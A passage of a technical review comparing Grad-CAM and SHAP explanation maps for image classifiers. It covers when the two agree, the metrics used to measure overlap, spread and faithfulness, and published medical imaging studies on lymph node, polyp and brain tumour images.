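The second-order term made little difference in Cai's experiments, which covered 12 networks and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. One test fades out the pixels that a map highlights and measures the relative fall in the network's confidence. For ResNet-50, at the layer before pooling, the average fall was 43.82 percent with Grad-CAM and 43.84 percent with ShapleyCAM. Cai tested no medical images and compared none of the maps with SHAP values for pixels, so these experiments don't show how well the approximation holds on a scan.

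### An earlier target layer

Papers often describe applying Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, but in most networks this layer is not directly before average pooling. A normalisation step and a ReLU usually come in between, as Cai points out, and these are enough to break the equality.

The 2 by 2 grid shows why if the convolution produces −3 in the bottom left cell of channel two. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the cell still contributes nothing to the score. Its gradient is also zero, but Grad-CAM uses the channel's average gradient, which is −1/16 because of the top right cell. Multiplying −1/16 by −3 gives about 0.19. Channel one's average gradient falls to 1/8, so the top left cell now gets 0.5. After rescaling, the bottom left cell has more than a third of the peak intensity, only because of the choice of layer. HiResCAM, which uses each cell's own gradient, still gives 2,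 −0.5, 0 and 0.

In Cai's fading test on ResNet-50, confidence fell by 43.82 percent with Grad-CAM at the layer before pooling and by 38.37 percent with Grad-CAM at the last convolution. HiResCAM, which matches Grad-CAM at the layer before pooling, produced a fall of 37.35 percent at the last convolution, so it did no better than Grad-CAM there despite its closer link to the Shapley value.

Still earlier layers have more convolutions between the cells and the score, and their gradients vary more from place to place. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successively earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet and found that the maps located the object progressively worse. They attribute this to early layers responding to local patterns such as edges. A SHAP map with early-layer cells as players would also contain those patterns, so some of the decline would occur with both methods.

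### A non-linear head

VGG-16 passes its last feature maps through three fully connected layers with ReLUs in between. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for HiResCAM or Grad-CAM with heads like this, and the first-order formula can fail completely. Suppose the head computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two cells, and both are 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either activation alone is set to 0. Small changes in $a$ or $b$ have no effect, so both gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. SHAP averages over the orders in which the cells can be added. The first cell added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each cell gets a value of 0.5. An X-ray with two patches of pneumonia, either of which would be enough for the diagnosis, could produce this pattern.

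The opposite error, highlighting a region that does not affect the score, also occurs in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet after permanently cutting the connections from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps. This kept the bottom 24 percent of the image from influencing the output. The network's top five predictions still included the correct category for 87.0 percent of the validation images.

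They then built 100 composite pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same species in the disconnected strip. On average, the strip held 22.7 percent of the Grad-CAM map's total strength, measured as the square root of the summed squares. In a second set, made with an image generator, it held 21.6 percent. HiResCAM gave the strip zero in both sets. Exact SHAP values for pixels in the strip would also be zero, by the dummy player axiom, because changing those pixels never changes the output. The disagreement therefore comes from Grad-CAM's use of one weight for an entire feature map, not from the SHAP calculation.

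### Pixels as players and wide receptive fields

The SHAP maps that medical studies show usually have pixels or superpixels as players. For a network with average pooling and a linear head, the linearity axiom connects them to the cells. The SHAP value of pixel $p$ for the score is the weighted sum of its SHAP values for all the activations:

$$\phi_p(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k\,\phi_p(A^k_{ij}).$$

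If each cell depended only on the square of pixels beneath it, and the baseline image produced zero activation everywhere, the efficiency axiom would make the SHAP values of the pixels in each square add up to the value of its cell. Summing the SHAP values within each square and setting negative totals to zero would then give the Grad-CAM map.

Removing negative values before summing, rather than after, can only enlarge the positive region, even when the SHAP values are exact. In the 2 by 2 example, the top right cell's −0.5 might be the sum of pixels that add 1 and others that subtract 1.5. A map of positive pixel values would show the first group, while Grad-CAM would leave the cell blank.

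In real networks, the pixels that affect a cell, known as its receptive field, extend well beyond the square beneath it and overlap with those of other cells. If the 4 in the top left cell arises only when the top left quarter of the image contains a bright patch and the bottom right quarter is dark, hiding either quarter reduces the activation to zero. Each quarter then receives half of the cell's value of 2, so the SHAP map marks two opposite corners. Grad-CAM puts the full value in the top left, because that is where the network stored the feature. Both maps are correct about what they measure, but only the SHAP map includes the bottom right pixels, on which the feature also depended.

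In the network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the enlarged HiResCAM maps are blank over the bottom 61 percent of the image, although only the bottom 24 percent has no influence on the score. Pixels in the band between can change the score through cells higher up, so they can have positive or negative SHAP values even though the map is blank there.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps made by hiding patches of the image one at a time. Over 2,510 everyday photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. They present this as an advantage over most of the alternatives, and it was higher than the 0.208 for CAM, but it is weak agreement in absolute terms. Hiding one patch while all the others stay visible is only one of the comparisons that enter a SHAP value. Their networks also had several fully connected layers, so wide receptive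 fields explain at most part of the weak agreement.

### A baseline other than zero activation

SHAP subtracts the baseline from the input before it assigns credit, and Grad-CAM subtracts nothing. For cells with a baseline activation of $B^k_{ij}$, the earlier rule for pixel brightnesses, which Lundberg and Lee state for linear models in general, becomes

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k\,(A^k_{ij}-B^k_{ij}).$$

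Suppose that channel two of the 2 by 2 example, which has a weight of −1, responds to healthy tissue, and that its average activation in other patients is 1 in every cell. With these patients as the baseline, the SHAP values change from 2, −0.5, 0 and 0 to 2.25, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The bottom cells now support the diagnosis because they lack a sign of health that other patients have. The positive SHAP region therefore covers three cells, while Grad-CAM still highlights only the top left one.

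Painting absent pixels black doesn't restore the zero baseline, because convolutional and normalisation layers usually add constants that can make feature maps non-zero even for a completely black image. To get exact equality, a user has to set the activations themselves to zero inside the network, but this may create feature maps that no real image would produce.

### Probabilities in place of class scores

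If a classifier has a single output for one disease, a SHAP map of the probability has the same positive region as in the exact case. The probability always rises with the class score, so a cell that raises one also raises the other, whichever cells are already present. The relative sizes of the values change, however, as in the earlier comparison of score and probability, where region B's share shrank. If a study displays only the strongest values, a region whose share shrinks may be missing from the SHAP map but still appear in the Grad-CAM map.

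With softmax, the region itself can move. Cai shows what happens if Grad-CAM starts from the probability $p_c$ of class $c$. Writing $E_k$ for the map of class $k$'s score before ReLU, the new map is

$$E^{\text{prob}}_c=p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

A SHAP map of the probability of one diagnosis shows how much each part of the image supports that diagnosis relative to the others. Suppose a model has only two classes, and an image cell adds 2 to the score for glioma and 3 to the score for meningioma. A Grad-CAM map of the glioma score highlights the cell, but the cell's SHAP value for the probability of glioma is negative. Calculating both maps from the probability makes their positive regions match again. With three or more classes, the regions may not match even then, because Grad-CAM weights the other classes by their probabilities for the complete image, whereas SHAP also uses images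 with cells missing, for which the probabilities differ.

Another problem with Grad-CAM maps of the probability is that they shrink when the classifier is nearly certain, because the factors $p_k$ approach zero. Rescaling usually hides this, but Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl for which the network's probability exceeded $1-10^{-15}$ and the map failed to highlight the animal. SHAP is less vulnerable because it measures the entire rise from the baseline to the final probability, including the steep part of the curve.

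### Absolute values

Some figures show absolute SHAP values. In the 2 by 2 example, the top right cell then appears as 0.5, a quarter of the peak, as though it supported the diagnosis. This mismatch with Grad-CAM comes only from the display, because the SHAP calculation is unchanged.

On medical images, much of a map may be negative. In the ResNet that Berens trained on retinal photographs, an average of 27 percent of the activations in the evidence maps were positive for images with disease. ReLU would blank the remaining 73 percent, while a map of absolute values would colour them in. When Berens trained a version with a penalty on the total size of the evidence, the positive share was 55 percent, so the effect of choosing ReLU or absolute values depends heavily on how the network is trained.

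Taking absolute values of the gradients inside Grad-CAM has a different effect, because it makes a channel that counts against a class count for it. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried this, the share of ImageNet photographs on which the box drawn from the map missed the object fell by about 1.5 percentage points. They note that most of these photographs contain only one category, so the test hardly penalises a map for highlighting evidence for another category.

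### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector of numbers, called a token, and its attention layers repeatedly update each token using information from the others. By the last layer, the token at a given position may depend heavily on distant patches. Wide receptive fields cause the same problem, but in a transformer the mixing can vary from image to image because the attention weights are computed separately for each one.

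Some transformers, such as the Swin Transformer, average their final tokens and feed the result to a linear layer. The derivation then holds exactly, with tokens as players and zero vectors as the baseline. The resulting map covers token positions and can look quite different from a SHAP map computed by hiding patches of the input. Other transformers classify from a single extra token that belongs to no patch. Their final patch tokens don't feed the score, so the gradients for those tokens are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier layer.

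Cai's results suggest that the choice of layer matters much more in the smallest Swin Transformer than in a ResNet. Fading out the pixels that Grad-CAM highlighted lowered the network's confidence by 39.11 percent on average when the map came from the layer before pooling, and by 10.58 percent when it came from the first normalisation layer of the last block, before the final round of attention. Maps from that normalisation layer with randomly chosen channel weights lowered it by 16.60 percent.

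## How overlap, spread and faithfulness are measured

Under the conditions for exact equality, the positive SHAP values and the Grad-CAM map are identical. Most published pairs of maps don't meet these conditions, so researchers need a score for how similar two maps are, or how well a map fits a lesion mask. Computing such a score from the raw values takes several processing steps, and each can create or hide agreement.

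*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) applies a typical sequence of steps to microscope images of lymph node tissue. The program takes the absolute value of every SHAP value, scales each map from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above a threshold. It then compares the remaining region with a pathologist's outline of the tumour.

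### From raw values to a region

#### Signs and colours

For comparing SHAP with Grad-CAM, keeping only the positive SHAP values is better than taking absolute values. Suppose a SHAP map has strong positive values in all 10 cells of a lesion and equally strong negative values in 10 cells of healthy tissue. Keeping only positive values leaves exactly the lesion, while taking absolute values also includes the 10 healthy cells. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) keeps only positive values because Grad-CAM and its relatives produce no negative ones. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values for every method.

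A colour image has three SHAP values per pixel, one for red, one for green and one for blue. If they are 2, −2 and 0.5, their sum is 0.5 but their absolute values add up to 4.5. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark with computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, tries ten ways of combining the channels because the field has no agreed rule. It reports the best result for each method and measure, which shows what a method can achieve but not what a user would get from one fixed rule.

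#### Scaling and smoothing

Scaling a map to run from 0 to 1 removes information about its strength. It can also shift zero. If SHAP values run from −1 to 1, a pixel with no effect ends up at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.3 would include it. Discarding negative values before scaling avoids this.

A single extreme pixel can also shrink the region. If one pixel has a value of 1 and a thousand lesion pixels have 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 removes the whole lesion. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) scales brain maps by their 99th percentile instead of their maximum. In this example, the 99th percentile of an image of 50,176 pixels would be 0.2, so the scaled lesion would stay above the threshold.

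The same neuroimaging study smooths its maps over about 4 millimetres and widens the target regions by 2 millimetres, so that near misses get some credit. Smoothing can also make a scattered SHAP map look more like Grad-CAM, which is already smooth. The study takes absolute values before smoothing, so neighbouring pixels with SHAP values of 1 and −1 produce a solid highlight even though their effects cancel out. Smoothing first would give roughly zero.

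#### Thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as 0.5, keeps few pixels in a map with a sharp peak and many in a flat one. Keeping the top 20 percent of pixels gives every map a region of the same size, which makes locations easier to compare but hides how diffuse each map is. Otsu's method chooses a threshold for each map by splitting its pixel values into two groups with as little variation within each group as possible. It can return a region even when nothing in the map stands out.

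Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, shows that the choice of threshold can change how methods rank. The study compares seven methods, not including SHAP, on 500 images of skin lesions. LIME, which hides superpixels and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses, ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7. It rises because its overlap with the lesion masks stays the same while the other methods' scores fall. Costa da Silva, by contrast, found the same ranking at 0.3, at 0.7 and with Otsu's method. A change of threshold therefore doesn't always reverse a result, but readers can't check whether it does when a study reports only one threshold.

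Aksoy proposes plotting the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the curve. This avoids having to choose a single threshold, but a map with a few extreme pixels still scores poorly because its region is tiny at most thresholds.

Studies may also exclude some maps before averaging. Costa da Silva leaves out maps whose region covers less than 5 percent of the image, to remove uninformative ones. This would also remove a map that correctly marked a very small tumour.

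### Overlap and localisation

Suppose an image has 100 cells and a lesion covers 10 of them. The 20 cells with the highest values in a map include 9 of the lesion's cells. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, divides the shared area by the combined area. The map and the lesion share 9 cells and together cover 21, so

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|X\cap M|}{|X\cup M|}=\frac{9}{21}\approx0.43,$$

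where $X$ is the map's region and $M$ the lesion mask. The Dice coefficient divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|X\cap M|}{|X|+|M|}=\frac{18}{30}=0.60.$$

For a single pair of regions, Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Dice is therefore higher than IoU unless the overlap is zero or perfect, and a Dice of 0.60 in one study means about the same overlap as an IoU of 0.43 in another. Both formulas can also compare two maps, with the second map's region in place of the mask.

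IoU here cannot exceed 0.50, because even if the top 20 cells covered the entire lesion, 10 of them would lie outside it. Scores for small lesions are also more sensitive to small errors. A 10-by-10-pixel square shifted sideways by one pixel has a Dice of 0.90 with its original position, but a 3-by-3 square has a Dice of 0.67. *Continuous Dice Coefficient* (2019) therefore warns against using Dice to compare results on structures of different sizes.

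Accuracy, the share of cells on which map and mask agree, is an even worse measure for small lesions. The map in the example matches the mask on 88 of the 100 cells, but a blank map would match it on 90. *Towards a guideline for evaluation metrics in medical image segmentation* describes accuracy as uninformative in such cases.

The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside the lesion, and the score is the percentage of hits over many images. A map can spread over the entire image and still score a hit, so the pointing game does not measure diffuseness.

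Another measure adds up the attribution inside the lesion and divides it by the total:

$$\text{share inside}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}a_i}{\sum_i a_i},$$

where $a_i\geq0$ is the map's value in cell $i$. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark calls it relevance mass accuracy. Its designers prefer it to IoU because a classifier may need only part of an object, and a map that marks just this part can still get a perfect score.

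The share of attribution inside the lesion needs no threshold, so weak background values also affect it. If the map's top 20 cells have a value of 1 and the other 80 have 0, the share is 9/20, or 0.45. If the other 80 cells have 0.1 each, the share drops to 9.1/28, or about 0.33. IoU for the top 20 cells is 0.43 in both cases.

Rank correlation compares two maps without a mask or a threshold. For Spearman's version, the program ranks the cells of each map from highest to lowest and computes

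$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between cell $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of cells. If SHAP ranks four cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and Grad-CAM ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8. This formula assumes no ties, but Grad-CAM often has many, because ReLU sets all negative cells to zero. Software then gives tied cells their average rank and uses a more general formula. Rank correlation also gives the order of unimportant cells as much influence as the order of important ones, so noise in the background of a SHAP map can lower it even if both maps peak in the same place.

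The rank correlation that Chapagai and colleagues report for SHAP and Grad-CAM compares one number per map, not the maps cell by cell.

### Chance levels

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated map would get. For the pointing game and the share of a map's weight inside the lesion, a simple reference is the lesion's share of the image. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) uses this reference for images of bowel polyps. The polyp covers 15.4 percent of the image on average, so a perfectly even map would place that share of its weight on the polyp. The reference may be too low if polyps usually lie near the middle of the frame, because a map that always highlights the centre would beat it without explaining anything.

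The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of both regions. Suppose two unrelated maps each cover 80 of 100 cells. On average, they share 64 cells (80 percent of 80), so the expected Dice is 2 × 64/160 = 0.8. The smallest possible overlap is 60 cells, which still gives a Dice of 0.75. Two diffuse maps can therefore have a high Dice just because they are large. Two unrelated maps that each cover 10 cells have an expected Dice of 0.1.

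Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derive the chance level of IoU. They study whether two species tend to live on the same islands, but the mathematics also applies to cells of an image. If the regions cover shares $p$ and $q$ of the cells independently, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IoU}]=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

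The expected value is about 0.67 for two maps that each cover 80 percent of the image. For the lesion of 10 cells and the map region of 20, it is about 0.07, far below the observed 0.43. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected value from the observed one, which gives zero on average for unrelated regions and about 0.36 for the lesion example.

Their significance test also assumes that each cell is independent of the others, but neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar values. Applied to 50,176 pixels, the test would make weak agreement look highly significant. A more realistic reference is the overlap between one patient's SHAP map and another patient's Grad-CAM map. If this is nearly as high as the overlap between maps of the same patient, most of the agreement comes from something all the images share, such as the position of the lungs.

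### Spread

Normalised entropy and the Gini coefficient measure how evenly a map distributes its weight. Both start from the share of each cell, $p_i=|a_i|/\sum_j|a_j|$. Normalised entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln p_i,$$

where cells with a share of zero add nothing. It is 0 if one cell has all the weight and 1 if all cells have the same share. For the Gini coefficient, the program sorts the shares from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest, and computes

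$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+0.5}{n}.$$

The Gini coefficient runs in the opposite direction, with high values for concentrated maps. The values for an image of 100 cells are:

| Cells that share the weight evenly | Normalised entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) lists six properties that a measure of concentration should have and finds that, of the common measures it compares, only the Gini coefficient has all six. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies the Gini coefficient to absolute DeepSHAP values.

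Entropy depends on resolution, which is a practical drawback when comparing SHAP with Grad-CAM. Weight spread evenly over a tenth of the image has a normalised entropy of 0.50 on a grid of 100 cells and 0.79 on a grid of 50,176 pixels. The Gini coefficient is 0.90 on both. Researchers should resample a pixel-level SHAP map and a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map to the same grid before comparing their entropy.

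Neither measure depends on where the cells lie. Ten adjacent cells and ten cells scattered across the image get the same score, although only the scattered ones make the map look diffuse. One remedy is to merge neighbouring cells and measure again. Suppose the image is a 10 by 10 grid and the program merges it into 25 blocks of four cells. The entropy falls to 0.33 if the ten cells form a 2 by 5 rectangle that fills two blocks and half of a third, and rises to 0.72 if they lie in ten different blocks. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) measures attribution maps at several such scales.

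Settings in the SHAP software can also determine much of the result in advance. By default, KernelSHAP gives non-zero values to at most ten players, which guarantees a Gini coefficient of at least 0.8 for an image of 50 superpixels. "Entropy" and "Gini" also don't always describe an attribution map. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) calculates both from the texture of medical images, so a high entropy there describes the X-ray rather than its explanation.

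### Faithfulness

Faithfulness tests change the image and record the classifier's response. In a deletion test, the program removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and plots the classifier's output after each step. A low area under this curve is good because it means the output fell quickly. In an insertion test, the program starts from an image with all pixels removed and restores the most important ones first, so a high area is good. Zhang and colleagues also report the insertion area minus the deletion area as a single score.

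The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in output during deletion:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(f(x)-f(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for the complete image and $f(x_k)$ the output after step $k$. A made-up classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for the complete image:

| Order of removal | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | All removed | AOPC | Deletion area |
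|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By SHAP value | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

The AOPC and the deletion area add up to 1 in both rows. When both metrics use the same steps and replacement, they carry the same information, so good results on both count as one piece of evidence.

These faithfulness scores use only how a map ranks the pixels. A map with all its weight in one corner and a nearly even map get identical scores if they rank the pixels in the same order, so a diffuse map can be perfectly faithful. The result also depends on whether faithfulness is measured on class scores or probabilities. If removing a region lowers a class score from 8 to 4, a single-disease classifier's predicted probability falls by less than 0.02. *Playing the network backward* (2026) measures faithfulness on class scores for this reason.

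Deletion and insertion test whether a map shows what the classifier uses, not whether it shows the disease. If a classifier recognises pneumonia by a scanner mark, a map that highlights the mark should score well on these tests, even though it would score poorly against a lesion mask. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore treats the two kinds of measure as complementary. Comparing a map with a lesion mask assumes that the classifier uses the lesion. Faithfulness tests such as deletion and insertion avoid this assumption, but they feed the classifier images unlike any it has seen.

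#### The replacement image

The score depends on how the program removes pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares several options for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When the program painted the removed patches with an extreme black value, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order, so Grad-CAM appeared little better than chance. When it blocked the patches inside the network instead, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. Grad-CAM's score barely changed, but random removal did much less damage without the black patches.

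*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 everyday photographs, and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with what replaced the deleted pixels. The paper proves that this can happen even when the model's score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, $\sum_i w_ix_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with black lowers the score by $w_ix_i$, so the best map ranks pixels by this product. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$, so maps based only on the gradient, which is $w_i$ here, do best.

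For this simple classifier, $w_ix_i$ is also the SHAP value with a black baseline, so a SHAP map with that baseline has an advantage in a deletion test that paints pixels black. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) avoids a similar advantage by replacing pixels with the average colour when some of the tested methods use black. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) normally uses a blurred image as the replacement but switches to black for images of the bowel, because blurred patches could look like polyps.

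Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were steadier across 11 replacements. But insertion starts from an artificial image, and about 80 percent of the score accumulated while the image was still far from natural, so this steadiness doesn't necessarily indicate reliability. A map may score well just because it quickly makes the image look normal again. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps directly for the insertion curve. A high score shows that the restored pixels are enough to bring back the output when they are restored in that order and with that replacement.

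## Agreement and disagreement in medical imaging studies

Studies that compare SHAP and Grad-CAM on medical images reach opposite results, even with the same type of network. Costa da Silva found that the SHAP regions of a ResNet-50 matched pathologists' outlines of lymph node tumours better than its Grad-CAM regions did, with an average IoU of 0.43 against 0.36. Asare and colleagues found the reverse for a ResNet-50 on bowel polyps, where the IoU with the polyp outlines was 0.21 for SHAP and 0.40 for Grad-CAM. Several other studies describe SHAP maps as scattered, but some rely on visual inspection, and one applies SHAP to a classifier that barely recognises some of the diseases.

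### Lymph node tissue

The tissue images come from PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 220,026 patches from microscope slides of breast cancer patients' lymph nodes. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels and counts as positive if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Costa da Silva compared three networks, VGG19, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetB3, which had AUCs of 0.968, 0.974 and 0.987 respectively. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

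The study computed SHAP values using DeepSHAP, with pixels as players and 200 tumour-free patches as the baseline. It took the absolute values and thresholded each map with Otsu's method. It also included Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each channel using only positive gradients and gives some positions more influence than others. The reference set was 2,847 patches with tumour outlines.

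| Map | IoU, VGG19 | IoU, ResNet-50 | IoU, EfficientNetB3 | AOPC | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The average Dice score was 0.68 between the SHAP and Grad-CAM++ regions, 0.59 between SHAP and Grad-CAM, and 0.62 between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ therefore overlapped more with SHAP than with Grad-CAM, the method it is based on.

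Part of the reason may be how each method treats evidence against the diagnosis. Ordinary Grad-CAM subtracts it. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients when it weights the channels, so this evidence lowers the values in its map only slightly. Absolute SHAP values don't subtract it either. Repeating the comparison with only positive SHAP values would test this explanation, but the study reports only absolute values.

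A Dice of 0.68 could arise by chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 68 percent of a patch have an expected Dice of 0.68. Costa da Silva gives neither the size of the regions nor a chance level. The labels could also cause overlap. A patch is positive only if its central square contains tumour, so a network may rely on the centre of every patch. A SHAP map of one patch might then overlap quite well with a Grad-CAM map of another.

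The comparison with the pathologists' outlines has a similar problem. Some patches are entirely tumour, and on those any region covering half the patch has an IoU of 0.5, wherever it lies. Averaged over the three networks, the Dice with the outlines was 0.56 for SHAP and 0.61 for Grad-CAM++, so the two maps overlapped more with each other than with the tumour. This would make sense if the networks used only part of the tumour, such as the part near the centre, but two large highlighted regions could also produce the same numbers.

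The small patches probably made ordinary Grad-CAM perform worse. ResNet-50 shrinks an image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a 96-by-96-pixel patch leaves a grid of only 3 by 3 cells unless it was enlarged first, which the study doesn't mention. But Grad-CAM++ uses the same grid and reached 0.48 with this network, so the coarse grid can't be the whole explanation.

SHAP had the best faithfulness scores, which measure how well a map predicts the networks' response to missing pixels, but its maps did not fit the pathologists' outlines best. Its deletion area was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.32 for Grad-CAM, and its insertion area was 0.88, compared with 0.86 and 0.81. The lead over Grad-CAM++ is small, and there is no baseline in which pixels are removed in random order.

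Costa da Silva reports no significant difference in IoU between SHAP and Grad-CAM++ for EfficientNetB3 (p = 0.12). This is hard to reconcile with the confidence intervals, which are 0.453 to 0.467 for SHAP and 0.515 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM++. A gap that large over thousands of patches should be highly significant. The intervals are slightly too narrow because the calculation counts all 2,847 patches, even though the study excluded misclassified patches and near-empty maps.

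The study also concludes that better classifiers produce better-located maps, based on a rank correlation of 0.81 between AUC and IoU over 15 combinations of network and explanation method. Recalculating the correlation from the 15 published averages gives only about 0.50. More importantly, the 15 combinations include only three networks, and so only three AUC values. IoU does rise with AUC for every explanation method, but the networks also differ in design, and three are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of design.

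### Polyps

Asare and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 4,000 endoscopy images in eight categories. They then tested localisation on a related collection in which doctors had outlined polyps pixel by pixel. They removed 107 images that closely resembled training or validation images and drew 500 at random from the remaining 893. Grad-CAM was fast enough to run on all 500, but they computed SHAP and LIME maps for only 50. Their SHAP method was expected gradients, which they applied with pixels as the players.

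| Network and map | Images | Peak inside polyp | Weight inside polyp | Polyp's share of image | IoU of top 20% of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 500 | 86.8% | 55.3% | 15.4% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | 50 | 60.0% | 43.1% | 16.1% | 0.30 |
| ResNet-50, SHAP | 50 | 50.0% | 27.0% | 16.1% | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 500 | 72.8% | 57.5% | 15.4% | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16, LIME | 50 | 58.0% | 32.5% | 16.1% | 0.24 |
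| ViT-B/16, SHAP | 50 | 50.0% | 25.2% | 16.1% | 0.17 |

With ResNet-50, an average of 73 percent of the SHAP weight lay outside the polyp, which covered about a sixth of the image. These figures imply that a pixel inside the polyp had about twice the weight of a pixel outside it, compared with about seven times for Grad-CAM. The SHAP maps still contained some information about location, since their peak fell inside the polyp in half the images, more often than expected by chance.

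The 95 percent confidence intervals for the weight inside the polyp don't overlap (22.1 to 32.3 percent for SHAP and 53.3 to 57.3 percent for Grad-CAM), so the small SHAP sample doesn't account for the difference. Poor classification doesn't account for it either, because ResNet-50 correctly labelled 97.8 percent of the 500 images as polyps. The gap is about as large with the vision transformer, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks.

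Weak background values could explain part of SHAP's lower scores, because they reduce the share of weight inside the polyp. But the last column of the table covers only the strongest fifth of each map, and SHAP still scored about half as well as Grad-CAM there. An unrelated region covering a fifth of the image would have an IoU of roughly 0.10 with a typical polyp in this set.

Resolution may also explain part of the difference. If positive and negative SHAP values alternate within a polyp, a threshold keeps some of its pixels and drops their neighbours, leaving holes in the region. Grad-CAM fills such gaps when it enlarges its coarse grid. Averaging the SHAP values over the same grid before scoring would show how much of the difference comes from resolution, but Asare and colleagues report scores only for the original maps.

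The LIME results are weak evidence that larger players help. LIME uses superpixels. With ResNet-50, it put 43.1 percent of its weight inside the polyp, compared with 27.0 percent for SHAP on the same number of images. But LIME also calculates its values differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of player size.

### Brain tumours and malaria parasites

Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues (2026), in *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification*, describe their SHAP maps as more diffuse than Grad-CAM. They report that Grad-CAM highlighted compact tumour regions, while SHAP and LIME often produced fragments scattered over healthy areas. They used one network to remove noise from each MRI slice, then a ResNet-50 to classify the slice as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. The classifier was right on 98.93 percent of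 1,311 test images.

The numbers in this comparison are difficult to interpret. Grad-CAM had a "Focus Ratio" of 0.678, SHAP 0.526 and LIME 0.510, apparently averaged over 24 images. The paper doesn't define the ratio or state which SHAP method was used. It also mentions no tumour outlines, so 0.678 can't be read as the share of attribution inside tumours. A compact map can also highlight the wrong place, as the results of Akter and colleagues for pituitary tumours showed.

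Alelyani and colleagues found almost no difference between Grad-CAM and SHAP in their deletion results. Removing the regions that each method marked as important lowered the classifier's score by 0.550 for Grad-CAM and 0.554 for SHAP. If the SHAP maps were as diffuse as the researchers describe, this apparently did not make them less faithful. LIME, which had the lowest Focus Ratio, produced the largest drop, 0.581.

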